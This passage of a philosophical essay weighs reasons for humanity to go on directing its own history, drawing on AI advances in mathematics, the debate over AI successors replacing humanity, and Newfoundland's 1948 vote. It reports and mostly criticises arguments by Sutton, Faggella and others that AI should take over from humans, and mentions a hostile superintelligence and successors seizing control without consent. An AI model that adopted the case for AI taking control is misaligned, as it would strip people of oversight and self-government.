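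Scheffler's concern is different. He mostly wants the future to preserve what we already value, and Knutzen points out that a culture could do that without ever progressing. People who happen to have projects that aim at progress would mind, but progress would not matter in itself.

Knutzen's main example is science, which is a goal-directed project, meaning one that people could complete. Its goal is a systematic comprehension of nature. He thinks art has no such goal, so it makes sense to ask whether continuing art would be good, but not whether completing it would be. Knutzen calls the value of continuing something perpetuation-value, and the value of completing it, or of getting closer, progress-value. Only worthwhile goals have progress-value, so a climber who is halfway up has no reason to go on merely because she has started.

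Knutzen compares science to a relay race, which the whole team wins even though only one runner crosses the line. If the race lasted for several lifetimes, the early runners would never learn the result, but they would have contributed to it as much as the people who were there to celebrate. He adds that it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution, and that a person who has done nothing for physics can still hope that somebody completes it. Wanting a team to win also does not require thinking that the team is a being with interests of its own. Knutzen therefore avoids the weak point in comparing humanity's end with a patient's death, because he does not have to treat humanity as a victim in addition to its members.

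He doesn't count justice as a reason for humanity to continue. We ought to feed the hungry and make institutions fair, but we owe this to whoever exists, and it would be absurd to keep the species going so that there are hungry people to feed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

Knutzen also thinks progress matters for reasons beyond making people better off. He thinks discovering a unified theory of all physical forces would be meaningful even if it left everyone's welfare unchanged. In his view, we might reasonably prefer a shorter future that reached humanity's full cultural potential to a longer one that achieved little, even if the longer one contained more welfare overall.

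Knutzen raises an objection to his own view. Imagine people holding lights in a chain across the land, forming a beautiful pattern visible only from space. Nobody is there to see it, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. This would be pointless, and progress that improves nobody's life might seem pointless in the same way. Knutzen replies that people who do science value its goal and find meaning in taking part, whereas the people in the chain do not. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how strong the reason to pursue such progress is. He allows that considerations of welfare might almost always outweigh it.

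### A race with a finishing line

The futility objection, that a history that ends has no value to lose, has little force against a project like this. Ending doesn't make a race worthless, since the runners are trying to finish it. If physicists completed a theory of nature, people would have done what they set out to do, even though the death of the Sun might later destroy every copy of the theory and everyone who understood it. If Alvy Singer asked why that matters when nobody remembers it, he would be demanding permanence, which was never part of the goal.

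Humanity's eventual end is also a weak excuse for cutting science off early. Someone who stops a race two laps early cannot excuse it by pointing out that the race was going to end anyway.

The equal-loss form requires the loss to be the same at every date, but on Knutzen's view the loss depends heavily on the date. Suppose, with invented figures, that each century of work settles half of the questions still open in science. If human inquiry stops after 100 years, half of today's questions remain. After 300 years an eighth remain, and after 1,000 years about one in a thousand. Science would lose practically nothing if inquiry ended in a billion years and very little if it ended in 2,000, but it would lose half of what it could have achieved if inquiry ended in 100. The value of completing science is bounded, unlike the total of happy lives, which grows for as long as good lives continue.

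An early end to humanity differs in kind from a late one only if people can finish science. Knutzen admits that parts of nature may be incomprehensible, or may be beyond minds like ours. In that case humanity's end would interrupt science whenever it came. An earlier end would be worse only because it prevented more progress, but the date would still matter.

Mogensen's objection to Frick also applies here. Finishing science would take many more generations, and if adding their lives is neutral in the greedy sense, it might cancel out the good of the achievement. Knutzen is inclined to think that creating a happy person does some good, so the objection is less of a problem for him than for Bennett.

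A reason that depends on a goal also stops applying once people reach that goal. Knutzen accepts that, on this view, extinction would not be bad if humanity had never taken up any goal-directed projects, or if one day it had none left worth completing. He concedes that this may seem very implausible. A population that had completed its science a thousand years earlier might still have friendships, festivals and children, and most of us would think it terrible if they all vanished. Knutzen responds that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and that he has identified only one of them.

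### Masny's criticisms

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks that this reason, properly understood, would not expire at all. He grants that a whole future can be meaningful and asks what follows if its meaning works the same way as the meaning of one person's life. For the latter he relies on Susan Wolf, who doubted how much our projects depend on posterity. She holds that a meaningful life is spent actively engaged in worthwhile projects that the person cares about. Her examples are Einstein, Mother Teresa and Cézanne, and only Einstein's kind of work could ever be complete.

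Masny therefore adds art and justice to science. Art would continue even after the completion of the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that builders expected, when he wrote, to finish in 2026, more than 140 years after work began. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but it continues covertly in many places, and even keeping the existing laws in force takes constant effort. If these projects make our history meaningful, we will always have a reason to continue them.

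Knutzen can agree about art, because he never denied that continuing a practice has value. Art always gives us a reason to continue, but it doesn't show that an early end differs in kind from a late one. Music has no last piece, so it would break off in the middle whether humanity ended in sixty years or in a billion. The only difference we can point to is that a longer history would contain more music.

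Justice is a harder case. Knutzen seems right that we should not create people so that somebody can free them. Masny makes the different point that working together for justice gives a history meaning, as a campaigner's work gives meaning to her life. That is plausible, but it would be perverse to hope for more oppression so that there could be more liberation. People are admirable for dealing with the wrongs they find, so justice is a better reason for living people to keep making decisions than for creating more people.

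Masny also imagines a humanity that has never pursued any worthwhile project and lives in what Wolf calls "hazy passivity". A person living like that would have a reason to take something up, and parents have a reason to introduce their children to things they might come to love. By the same reasoning, a passive humanity would have a reason to begin science or art, and so to survive long enough to do it.

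This seems to be an improvement on Knutzen. If a disease had killed every human being 100,000 years ago, the loss would have included all the science that people have done since. Knutzen could let other theories, such as those that count welfare, account for that loss. But he has argued that the meaning of a discovery is not just a matter of welfare, and it is hard to see why that should be true only of discoveries people are already working towards.

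If Masny is right, though, it is less clear why it matters that the business is *unfinished* and not merely undone. Knutzen cannot say that we owe it to the people who began it, because he is sceptical of duties to the dead. His point about the climber also rules out saying that we should finish things just because we have started them. The best answer available to him is the relay race, in which people who have already run share in the achievement if their team finishes. An extinction 100,000 years ago would have deprived no scientist of that share, but an extinction now would deprive every scientist from the Babylonian astronomers onwards. This difference is real, but it seems small beside the loss of the science itself.

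Masny rejects Knutzen's claim that his own view gives time a special importance. Adding up happy lives treats time and space alike, as in Handfield's comparison of New York and Swindon. Knutzen thought projects were different because they unfold through history. Masny asks us to compare two futures in which humanity completes science with the same total effort, one in 50 years and the other in 5,000. For example, two billion people might work on it for 50 years, or 20 million at a time for 5,000 years, which is 100 billion years of work either way. He judges the two futures to be on a par. Even if we prefer steady progress to one giant leap, he says, people who count happy lives could equally prefer those lives spread out over time.

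He is probably right. Time matters to science because science usually takes a long time, and a shorter route to the same understanding would be no worse. So the date of a succession matters only because it affects how much people have done by then. If they completed science by 2076, a succession in 2086 would not interrupt it.

But Masny's comparison depends on the condition that the quick future is not a fluke and that billions of people work hard together to bring it about. The pace of recent mathematics does not come from any such effort.

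### The pace of AI mathematics

In July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1939. According to Fortune (2026), others had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next day.

In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to one model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, that another 27 per cent settle special cases, and that the proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rate as the most important. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, which settle a question by giving an exception to the proposed rule. Most of the others are general proofs, so they may contain ideas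 that people could learn and reuse.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the news had been that AI could match the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

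djbinder compares the shock with what professional Go players went through when the program AlphaGo overtook them. Go players can carry on competing with one another however strong the machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, and once somebody has proved a theorem it stays proved. This is close to Knutzen's distinction between continuing and completing. A machine that plays Go better than anyone leaves the game as it was, whereas a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis has used up a goal that people had pursued for more than 160 years.

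### When the work finishes early

Extinction would stop science, but a succession might speed it up. A defender of succession could therefore use Knutzen's argument to support it. AI systems may complete the sciences within decades, before they take over the direction of history, and unfinished science would then no longer be a reason for humans to keep control. This assumes that a machine's discoveries count as part of the same effort that humans began, which defenders of succession would have to show.

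The argument also assumes that we know what it would mean to finish science. Knutzen calls the goal of science clear, but Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, finds that mathematicians don't agree on theirs. Some want to solve problems, some think of mathematics as play or poetry, and others want to pass on a love of the subject. He argues that the goal cannot just be to prove theorems, because a computer could mechanically deduce one theorem after another from the standard axioms without anybody caring what they meant. Even a much cleverer machine that answered our most pressing questions and explained the answers beautifully would not by itself make people understand them.

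*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If Thurston is right, a proof that no human understands leaves the work unfinished. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those that OpenAI's model had solved. He tried to read the paper and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

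Knutzen's phrase "systematic comprehension of nature" also seems to require someone who comprehends. If that has to be a human, October's release created work as well as completing it. If a specialist needed a month to absorb each result, the 372 results would take one person 31 years. That is not much for a whole profession, since *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) estimates that the United States alone has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Few of them could read any particular paper, but the total labour is not the main obstacle.

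A lack of incentive may be a bigger obstacle. Bessis describes announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, shortly after leaving academic life, and never writing down the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would take it up, but later realized that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to do so. Machines could do the same to hundreds of problems at once, because whoever explains a proof usually gets less credit than whoever found it. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a mass of AI effort that flattens it before the original project reaches its full potential. So science could break off early without any catastrophe, if people had the answers and stopped trying to understand them.

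The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful about what people could do with the new results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), he writes that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless we are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. Someone who is happy with that won't see Knutzen's reason as a reason for humans to continue. Anyone else will think that much is still unfinished.

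New questions might also replace the old ones. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems left by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he hoped modern methods would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems that marked the limits of our knowledge. Litt expects an explosion of new mathematics and a greater need for mathematicians than ever. Tao is less sure about the supply of fruitful problems, which he says people are now mining in a non-renewable fashion.

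Braverman argues that mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking, so they are entitled to move the goalposts. Most theorems have no direct practical use, and their significance comes from the value people give them. If somebody invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold collapsed by dinner, he says, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts.

This would keep mathematics from ever being over, but it would also weaken Knutzen's answer to the objection. If people can always set a new goal, mathematics starts to resemble art, where they can finish single works but not the whole practice. Some work would then be incomplete whenever humanity ended, in sixty years or in a billion, so even a late end would not come after the work was done. An early end would still be worse, because people would have finished less.

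Unfinished science is a fairly weak objection to a succession that humans survive. People who no longer directed history could still attend seminars, read the machines' proofs and slowly come to understand them, perhaps with better teachers than they have now. Justice is different. If AI systems gave a population perfectly fair laws that it had no power to amend, its members might live under better institutions than any human society has managed, but they would not have learned to govern themselves fairly, and no machine could do that for them.

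## Proposals for artificial successors

According to the eventual-end objection, succession by AI would only hasten the end of human-directed history. Some people who welcome succession would not call it an end, because they think of AI systems as heirs who would carry on our history, much as children take over from their parents. If they are right, the argument from continuing history gives us no reason to prevent a succession, and perhaps a reason to bring one about.

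Supporters of succession argue that succession is inevitable or that human extinction is, that AI successors would be better than we are, and that successors could survive long after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They often don't separate these arguments, although each leads to a different conclusion about when succession should happen.

### The people who want successors

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler traces the idea of artificial successors to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent machines as our offspring. He expected them to work for us for a time and then go their own way, as we faded away like elderly parents.

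Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) said that we can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should embrace it with courage and pride. He explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, he said, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. Because people design AI systems, they can understand and alter them, and those systems will design others. Sutton ranks this change from replication to design with the formation of stars and the origin of life.

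He does not think it matters much whether our species survives the change. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says the "light of humanity" can go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told the magazine that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, calls the AI he hopes for a "worthy successor". In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, one of a series of interviews on the subject, he looks for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google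 DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Samuel traces the movement's growth over the past decade. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants advanced AI developed as fast as possible and has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed thinkers from effective accelerationism among his patron saints. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe, though attending a symposium doesn't show that someone agrees with its organizer.

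She also found the guests divided. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

### Whether a succession is bound to happen

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable.

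1. No government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four steps, but the argument is weaker than it looks. Countries agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals even though there is no world government. The fourth step is also doubtful for small differences in intelligence, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. It is more plausible for large differences, as the power humans have over chimpanzees suggests.

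Even if we accept every step, the argument doesn't establish when succession will happen. A succession that is certain by the year 3000 might still be avoidable in this century. Sutton's conclusion covers succession to "augmented humans" as well as to AI. If people with improved brains ran the world, human beings would arguably still be directing their own history.

Sutton also moves too quickly from claiming that succession is inevitable to claiming that we should be proud of it. Mrs Morrell's death was inevitable, and nobody thought this was a reason to welcome it. He does have other reasons, since he thinks that humanity's record is poor, that we should not feel entitled to control the future because we were here first, and that most people already have little say over governments and nuclear weapons. Patel answers that someone who disliked the tsar in 1900s Russia should still have asked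 what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering before joining them. Having little influence over one's government is also usually a reason to want more influence.

Sutton adds that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This is an important concession, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. People can't volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide. If they can choose its form or date, then those aren't inevitable, and those are the things that people who want to delay a succession care about.

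The LessWrong post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of such arguments to the fact that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that our replacement by AI would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may be true of many people, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so the explanation is a reason to check the arguments but not to reject them.

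### Successors for a dying species

In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider the possibility that extinction, not succession, will become unavoidable. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve the species. But if climate change could no longer be reversed in time, or an incurable virus kept spreading, they would want us to leave successors that could survive where we could not.

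Lavazza and Vilaça draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thinks that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value around it. If there is no valuable life elsewhere, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe, and value might end with it. They infer that we should try to save at least some of that value.

One proposal takes its model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother who fears that her sick daughter will die plans to have a robot, Klara, learn to imitate the girl and take her place. Real successors might also learn one person's voice, tastes, memories and affections. Others might not imitate any particular person, and might draw instead on general knowledge and the experiences of exemplary people.

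Nobody could build billions of such robots, so somebody would have to decide which people to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to choose only the young, exclude criminals, or prefer artists for their rich inner lives. They doubt that a divided world could agree in an emergency, and after extinction nobody could correct a mistake. So they suggest that people might vote to leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, which would look for the traits that best suit a flourishing society. But somebody would have to define flourishing for the algorithm and choose its training data, and people who disagreed about whom to copy would probably disagree about those choices too.

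Lavazza and Vilaça think that these robots would preserve part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy, even if they were not conscious. They could behave morally without having moral motives, and they might restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until beings like us existed again. That would be a better prospect than Kauppinen's Reset Event, because the robots could teach the new people what the old ones had done. The robots would have to work faster than evolution, which took about four billion years to produce humans, because on the estimate given earlier the Earth will lose the last of its oceans within three billion.

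Erler doubts the plan, partly because the resources it needs might do more good if spent on avoiding extinction, including on AI safety. Erler also argues that the plan offers little protection if AI itself is the threat, since a hostile superintelligence could interfere with it. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might thwart such an AI. Erler replies that friendly systems strong enough to protect the successors would presumably be strong enough to protect us.

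Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that an AI that destroyed us might be a kind of successor, because humans had made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had good descendants as well as bad ones. Erler finds this unlikely because, in the usual scenarios, the dangerous system is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly specified goal, for instance by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody would have given it the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want a successor to have.

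His most persuasive objection concerns consciousness. He asks how many of us would accept extra years of life in which we wrote a great novel or mastered the piano while as unaware as a sleepwalker, if nobody else would ever consciously read or hear the result. He thinks few would. He also imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing every field with no conscious observer. He doubts that such a world would have much value, and concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

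In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça accept that preventing extinction comes first and say they do not want to hasten it. They see no conflict between trying to prevent extinction and preparing for failure, as people do when they buy insurance. They also suggest that successors might combine computers with lab-grown human brain tissue, which could bring them closer to consciousness.

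The two efforts are compatible in principle, but they would compete for the same engineers and money, so Erler's point about priorities still holds. The comparison with insurance also supports him, because humanity would not be around to collect. The policy would be life insurance, which is worth buying only if there is a beneficiary. Conscious successors could be beneficiaries, but it is hard to see how unconscious ones could be, unless they brought conscious life back.

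The proposal that artificial successors take over after humanity dies out would be reasonable if they were conscious, but it doesn't support an earlier succession. Finite energy may make human extinction unavoidable in the very distant future, which would be a reason to have successors ready by then, but not to let them take over in the 2040s.

### Whether successors would be better

The argument for replacing humanity with better AI successors does not depend on humanity ending anyway. In a 2017 article discussed in Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's paper *'Humanity'*, Derek Shiller argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources. For example, if ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, and the same resources could support ten billion artificial minds at 200 each, the total view favours replacing the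 people today.

The argument would apply equally if humanity could last forever. It also has no stopping point, because the new minds would in turn have to give way to any that could live at a welfare level of 300. It assumes that welfare can move from one set of beings to another without loss. Most people who reject that assumption for humans, for example because a government that replaced its citizens with happier ones would not benefit the originals, will reject it here too.

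Faggella told his symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to only a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

Samuel replies in Vox that nobody assigns value from a cosmic vantage point. Value is always value to someone, she says, and we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it doesn't fully answer Faggella's argument about the flame. If the successors were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, and he could argue that replacing us would create more of that value.

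In her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counts only biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. So she can admit that AI successors might be happier or wiser than we are and still not want them to replace us.

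Page would presumably call this speciesism. Panickssery says biology has hardwired the preference into her. That can't justify it, since biology may also incline people to distrust foreigners. But its origin doesn't discredit it either. Scheffler makes this point about the wish for descendants who outlive us, observing that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that it isn't really love.

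She needs an account of how much partiality allows, and ordinary cases suggest one. A father may spend his savings on educating his own daughter rather than a more gifted child next door, but he may not steal from the neighbours to pay for it. Partiality towards humans would allow us not to build successors, because minds that never exist have no grounds for complaint. It would not allow us to mistreat successors that already existed and could suffer. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in a talk that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He would have a point if they were conscious, so the best time to act on a preference for our own kind is before anyone has built them.

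### Outlasting the Earth

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further role. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, though he didn't quite say that.

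The case for artificial successors has some force. People need oxygen, liquid water and mild temperatures, which the Earth will provide for only about another billion years. Machines could do without them. If artificial successors moved from star to star until the last stars burned out, in about 100 trillion years, their history could last 100,000 times as long as that of people who stayed on Earth.

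Anyone who makes this argument has given up the eventual-end objection, which depends on step 5, the claim that bringing forward an inevitable end adds little or nothing to the loss. If step 5 is true, postponing the end also adds little or nothing of value, so the successors' longer survival doesn't count in their favor. If the extra trillions of years are worth having, so are the billion years in which humans could have directed their own history.

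Each form of the objection applies to the successors as much as to us. The futility form implies that their history would be worthless because it would be finite. The equal-loss form implies that it would not matter when their last generation, or last machine, came. The excuse form implies that people would do no wrong by dismantling the successors as soon as they had built them, since the successors would have to stop working one day.

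A supporter can avoid this by saying that length does matter and that a succession makes history longer. But a longer history doesn't require an early succession. If AI systems took over in 100 years, they would have about 100 trillion years ahead of them. If they took over in a billion years, when people could no longer live on Earth, they would have 99.999 trillion. History would last equally long in both cases, but in the second, humans would direct the next billion years.

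The best reply is that humanity might die out before it has built any successors. If the risk of that were one per cent per century, waiting a century would mean a one per cent chance of losing 100 trillion years of machine history, an expected loss of a trillion years. Anyone who values a year of machine history as much as a year of ours should find this a powerful reason to build successors soon. But it supports only having them ready, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose, not putting them in charge while people can still govern themselves. It is also a reason to build them carefully, because a badly made successor could ruin the same 100 trillion years.

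This reply also assumes that the end people wanted to delay is the end of machine history. If human history stops when AI systems take over, their trillions of years do not make it longer.

### Which successors would continue our history

Whether human history stops at a succession depends partly on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns shows that philosophers who write about extinction use the word in different ways. The dictionary definition is all living human beings. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord talks about human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would include any new kind of moral agent we created.

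She tests the dictionary definition on three imaginary cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the last, everybody lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. Human beings survive in all three cases, but she thinks most of us would say that humanity was over, so humanity must consist of more than living members of the species.

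Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She rejects the view that humanity is only a set of abilities and achievements, such as reason, science, art and flourishing, all of which conscious machines could have. She notes that someone who cared only about the abilities should worry less about preventing our extinction, which will almost certainly happen one day, and more about making sure that something else has them by then. The table applies the definitions to different kinds of succession.

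| Meaning of "humanity" | People who survive under AI direction | Conscious AI systems | Robots without consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living human beings | Humanity continues | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Continues | Continues | Continues, if intelligence doesn't require consciousness |
| Humans and any other moral agents (Ord) | Continues | Continues, if they respond to moral reasons | Doubtful |
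| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Continues only if people keep all three | Ends | Ends |

On every definition, humanity can continue under AI direction even though people no longer direct their own history. So a supporter of succession who shows that humanity would survive has not shown that people would lose nothing. Finneron-Burns comes closest to recognizing this loss. She mentions a version of the virus case in which people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. By her definition, a population that AI systems had looked after for too long might cease to be humanity without anyone dying.

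Her reason for including bodies comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos it may not matter which species does science, but it can matter to us that ours does, because we feel kinship with it. This is close to Panickssery's view. It seems a good reason to care about human beings, but a weaker reason to say, as Finneron-Burns does, that a future of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction. If two people each want their own children to inherit their farm, and one has to leave it to a friend who loves it while the other has to let it go to ruin, their losses are not the same.

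Scheffler takes a position between hers and Bostrom's. In a footnote, he doubts that a nonhuman species would seem as good to us as our own survival, but allows that the prospect of nonhuman persons might console us. A possible reason, from his lectures, is that people want what he calls a personalized relation to the future. If others will remember us and keep up what we valued, the future seems like "a party one had to leave early" rather than a room full of strangers. Successors who knew our books and cared about our unfinished work would make the future less strange to us. They could reduce the misfortune of being the last human generation, whether that generation lived in this century or in a billion years.

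To be our heirs, artificial successors need a connection with us, and resemblance is not enough. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) responds to the objection that successors would be categorically different from us by citing a study in which GPT-4 closely resembled randomly chosen people in tests of personality, trust and cooperation. But a stranger on another continent may have the same personality as a dead man without being his heir. Successors have a stronger claim if they learned from us, as the researcher at Faggella's symposium pointed out. Learning is still only part of what makes an heir, since a conqueror can learn from the books in a library he has captured.

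Sutton told Patel that it is up to us whether to call AI systems our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about should be a choice. It is probably less of a choice than he thinks, because if AI systems displace humanity, calling them our offspring does not undo the loss. His own account of the universe also weakens the comparison with children. If the change from replication to design is as great as the origin of life, it does not much resemble one generation following another.

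Patel also argues that kinship would not be enough. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He would rather give AI systems good values, as parents try to do for their children without planning their lives. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts there are, but says people can still raise their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

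Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that most people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over hope to become those posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. If uploading preserves the person, which philosophers dispute, this could be what Erler calls a benign extinction, in which the species disappears but its members survive. Humanity would have ended by Finneron-Burns's definition, but the same people, with the same memories and plans, might still be running their affairs, so it would be odd to say that anyone had succeeded them. For people who had refused to upload or couldn't afford to, somebody new would be in charge. The same would be true for everyone if uploading only makes copies.

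The comparison with heirs also requires that someone leave the successors their inheritance. Children who take over the farm when their parents retire continue the family's history in a way that children who lock their parents out do not, even if both farm it equally well. Likewise, an AI successor with our culture and decent values could fail to continue our history if it took control without anyone's agreement. Sutton's remark about voluntary change is therefore more important than he makes it, because a voluntary handover might pass human history on, while successors that took over without one would be starting their own.

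## Newfoundland's vote to give up self-government

The voluntary change that Sutton asks for would require people to decide together to stop directing their own history. In 1948 the voters of Newfoundland, an island country off the east coast of Canada, made a similar decision on a smaller scale. They had lost their self-government in 1934, and they chose to become a Canadian province rather than take it back. Historians still argue about how free the choice was.

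### From dominion to province

Newfoundland's voters had rejected union with Canada in 1869, and from 1907 their country was a British dominion of equal standing with Canada. It depended on exports and was heavily in debt, so the Great Depression brought it close to bankruptcy. *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949* (Neary, 1983) describes how the country then gave up self-government. In 1933 a British royal commission recommended that Britain take responsibility for the country's finances and that Newfoundlanders give up parliamentary government. The legislature in St John's, the capital, agreed. In February 1934 a governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland, took over. They answered to the parliament in London.

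Newfoundlanders were to get self-government back, at their own request, once the country could support itself. But nobody defined what supporting itself meant or how people without a parliament should make the request. For the next twelve years they had no elections except municipal ones in St John's.

The Second World War made the country solvent. Canada and the United States built bases there, and in the summer of 1942 about 20,000 Newfoundlanders worked on defence construction. From 1941 the government in St John's lent Britain money without interest. Clement Attlee, then the British minister responsible for Newfoundland, visited in 1942 and found that the commissioners had done nothing to prepare for a return to self-government. He compared the Newfoundlander to a man who has sworn off drink after a drunken spell and is tired of abstaining, but does not quite trust himself to drink in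 moderation.

In 1944 officials in London planned to restore Newfoundland's self-government with an aid programme that the commissioners estimated would cost about $100 million. A joint board would have supervised the spending, and Newfoundland would have needed British agreement to borrow abroad. The commissioners warned that announcing the money before a vote would guarantee "an overwhelming vote in favour of a return to responsible government", meaning a government that answers to an elected legislature. The Treasury rejected the plan because Britain, which was borrowing heavily from Canada, could not afford it.

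In September 1945 a senior British official, P. A. Clutterbuck, went to Ottawa, where the British and Canadian governments agreed that Canada would not finance an independent Newfoundland but would welcome it as a province, which they called its "natural destiny". They also agreed that any hint of their cooperation would be disastrous, since the initiative had to come from Newfoundlanders.

An elected National Convention met in St John's from September 1946 to advise on the options for a referendum. Joseph Smallwood, its leading supporter of union with Canada, moved to include confederation, but on 28 January 1948 the delegates rejected his motion by 29 to 16. Smallwood then organized a mass petition. In March the British government put confederation on the ballot anyway, using a power it had always kept. According to FitzGerald (1992), in *The Confederation of Newfoundland with Canada, 1946-1949*,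 the government had decided to do this before the petitioners' telegrams reached the governor.

The British required an absolute majority, with a second vote between the two leading options if nobody won the first.

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government as it existed in 1933 | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
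| Commission of Government for five more years | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

Between the two votes, confederation gained about 14,300 supporters and responsible government gained only about 1,900. About 6,100 fewer people voted in the second. Newfoundland joined Canada at the end of March 1949.

### Conspiracy or choice

Opponents of union accused the British and Canadians of conspiracy at the time, and some Newfoundlanders still do. In his book *Don't Tell the Newfoundlanders*, the actor Greg Malone describes a three-year campaign of "connivance, duplicity, mendacity and abuse" (quoted in *Maclean's*). Moore (2025) reported on a history blog in August that a new film series was promoting the theory that Britain had fixed the vote.

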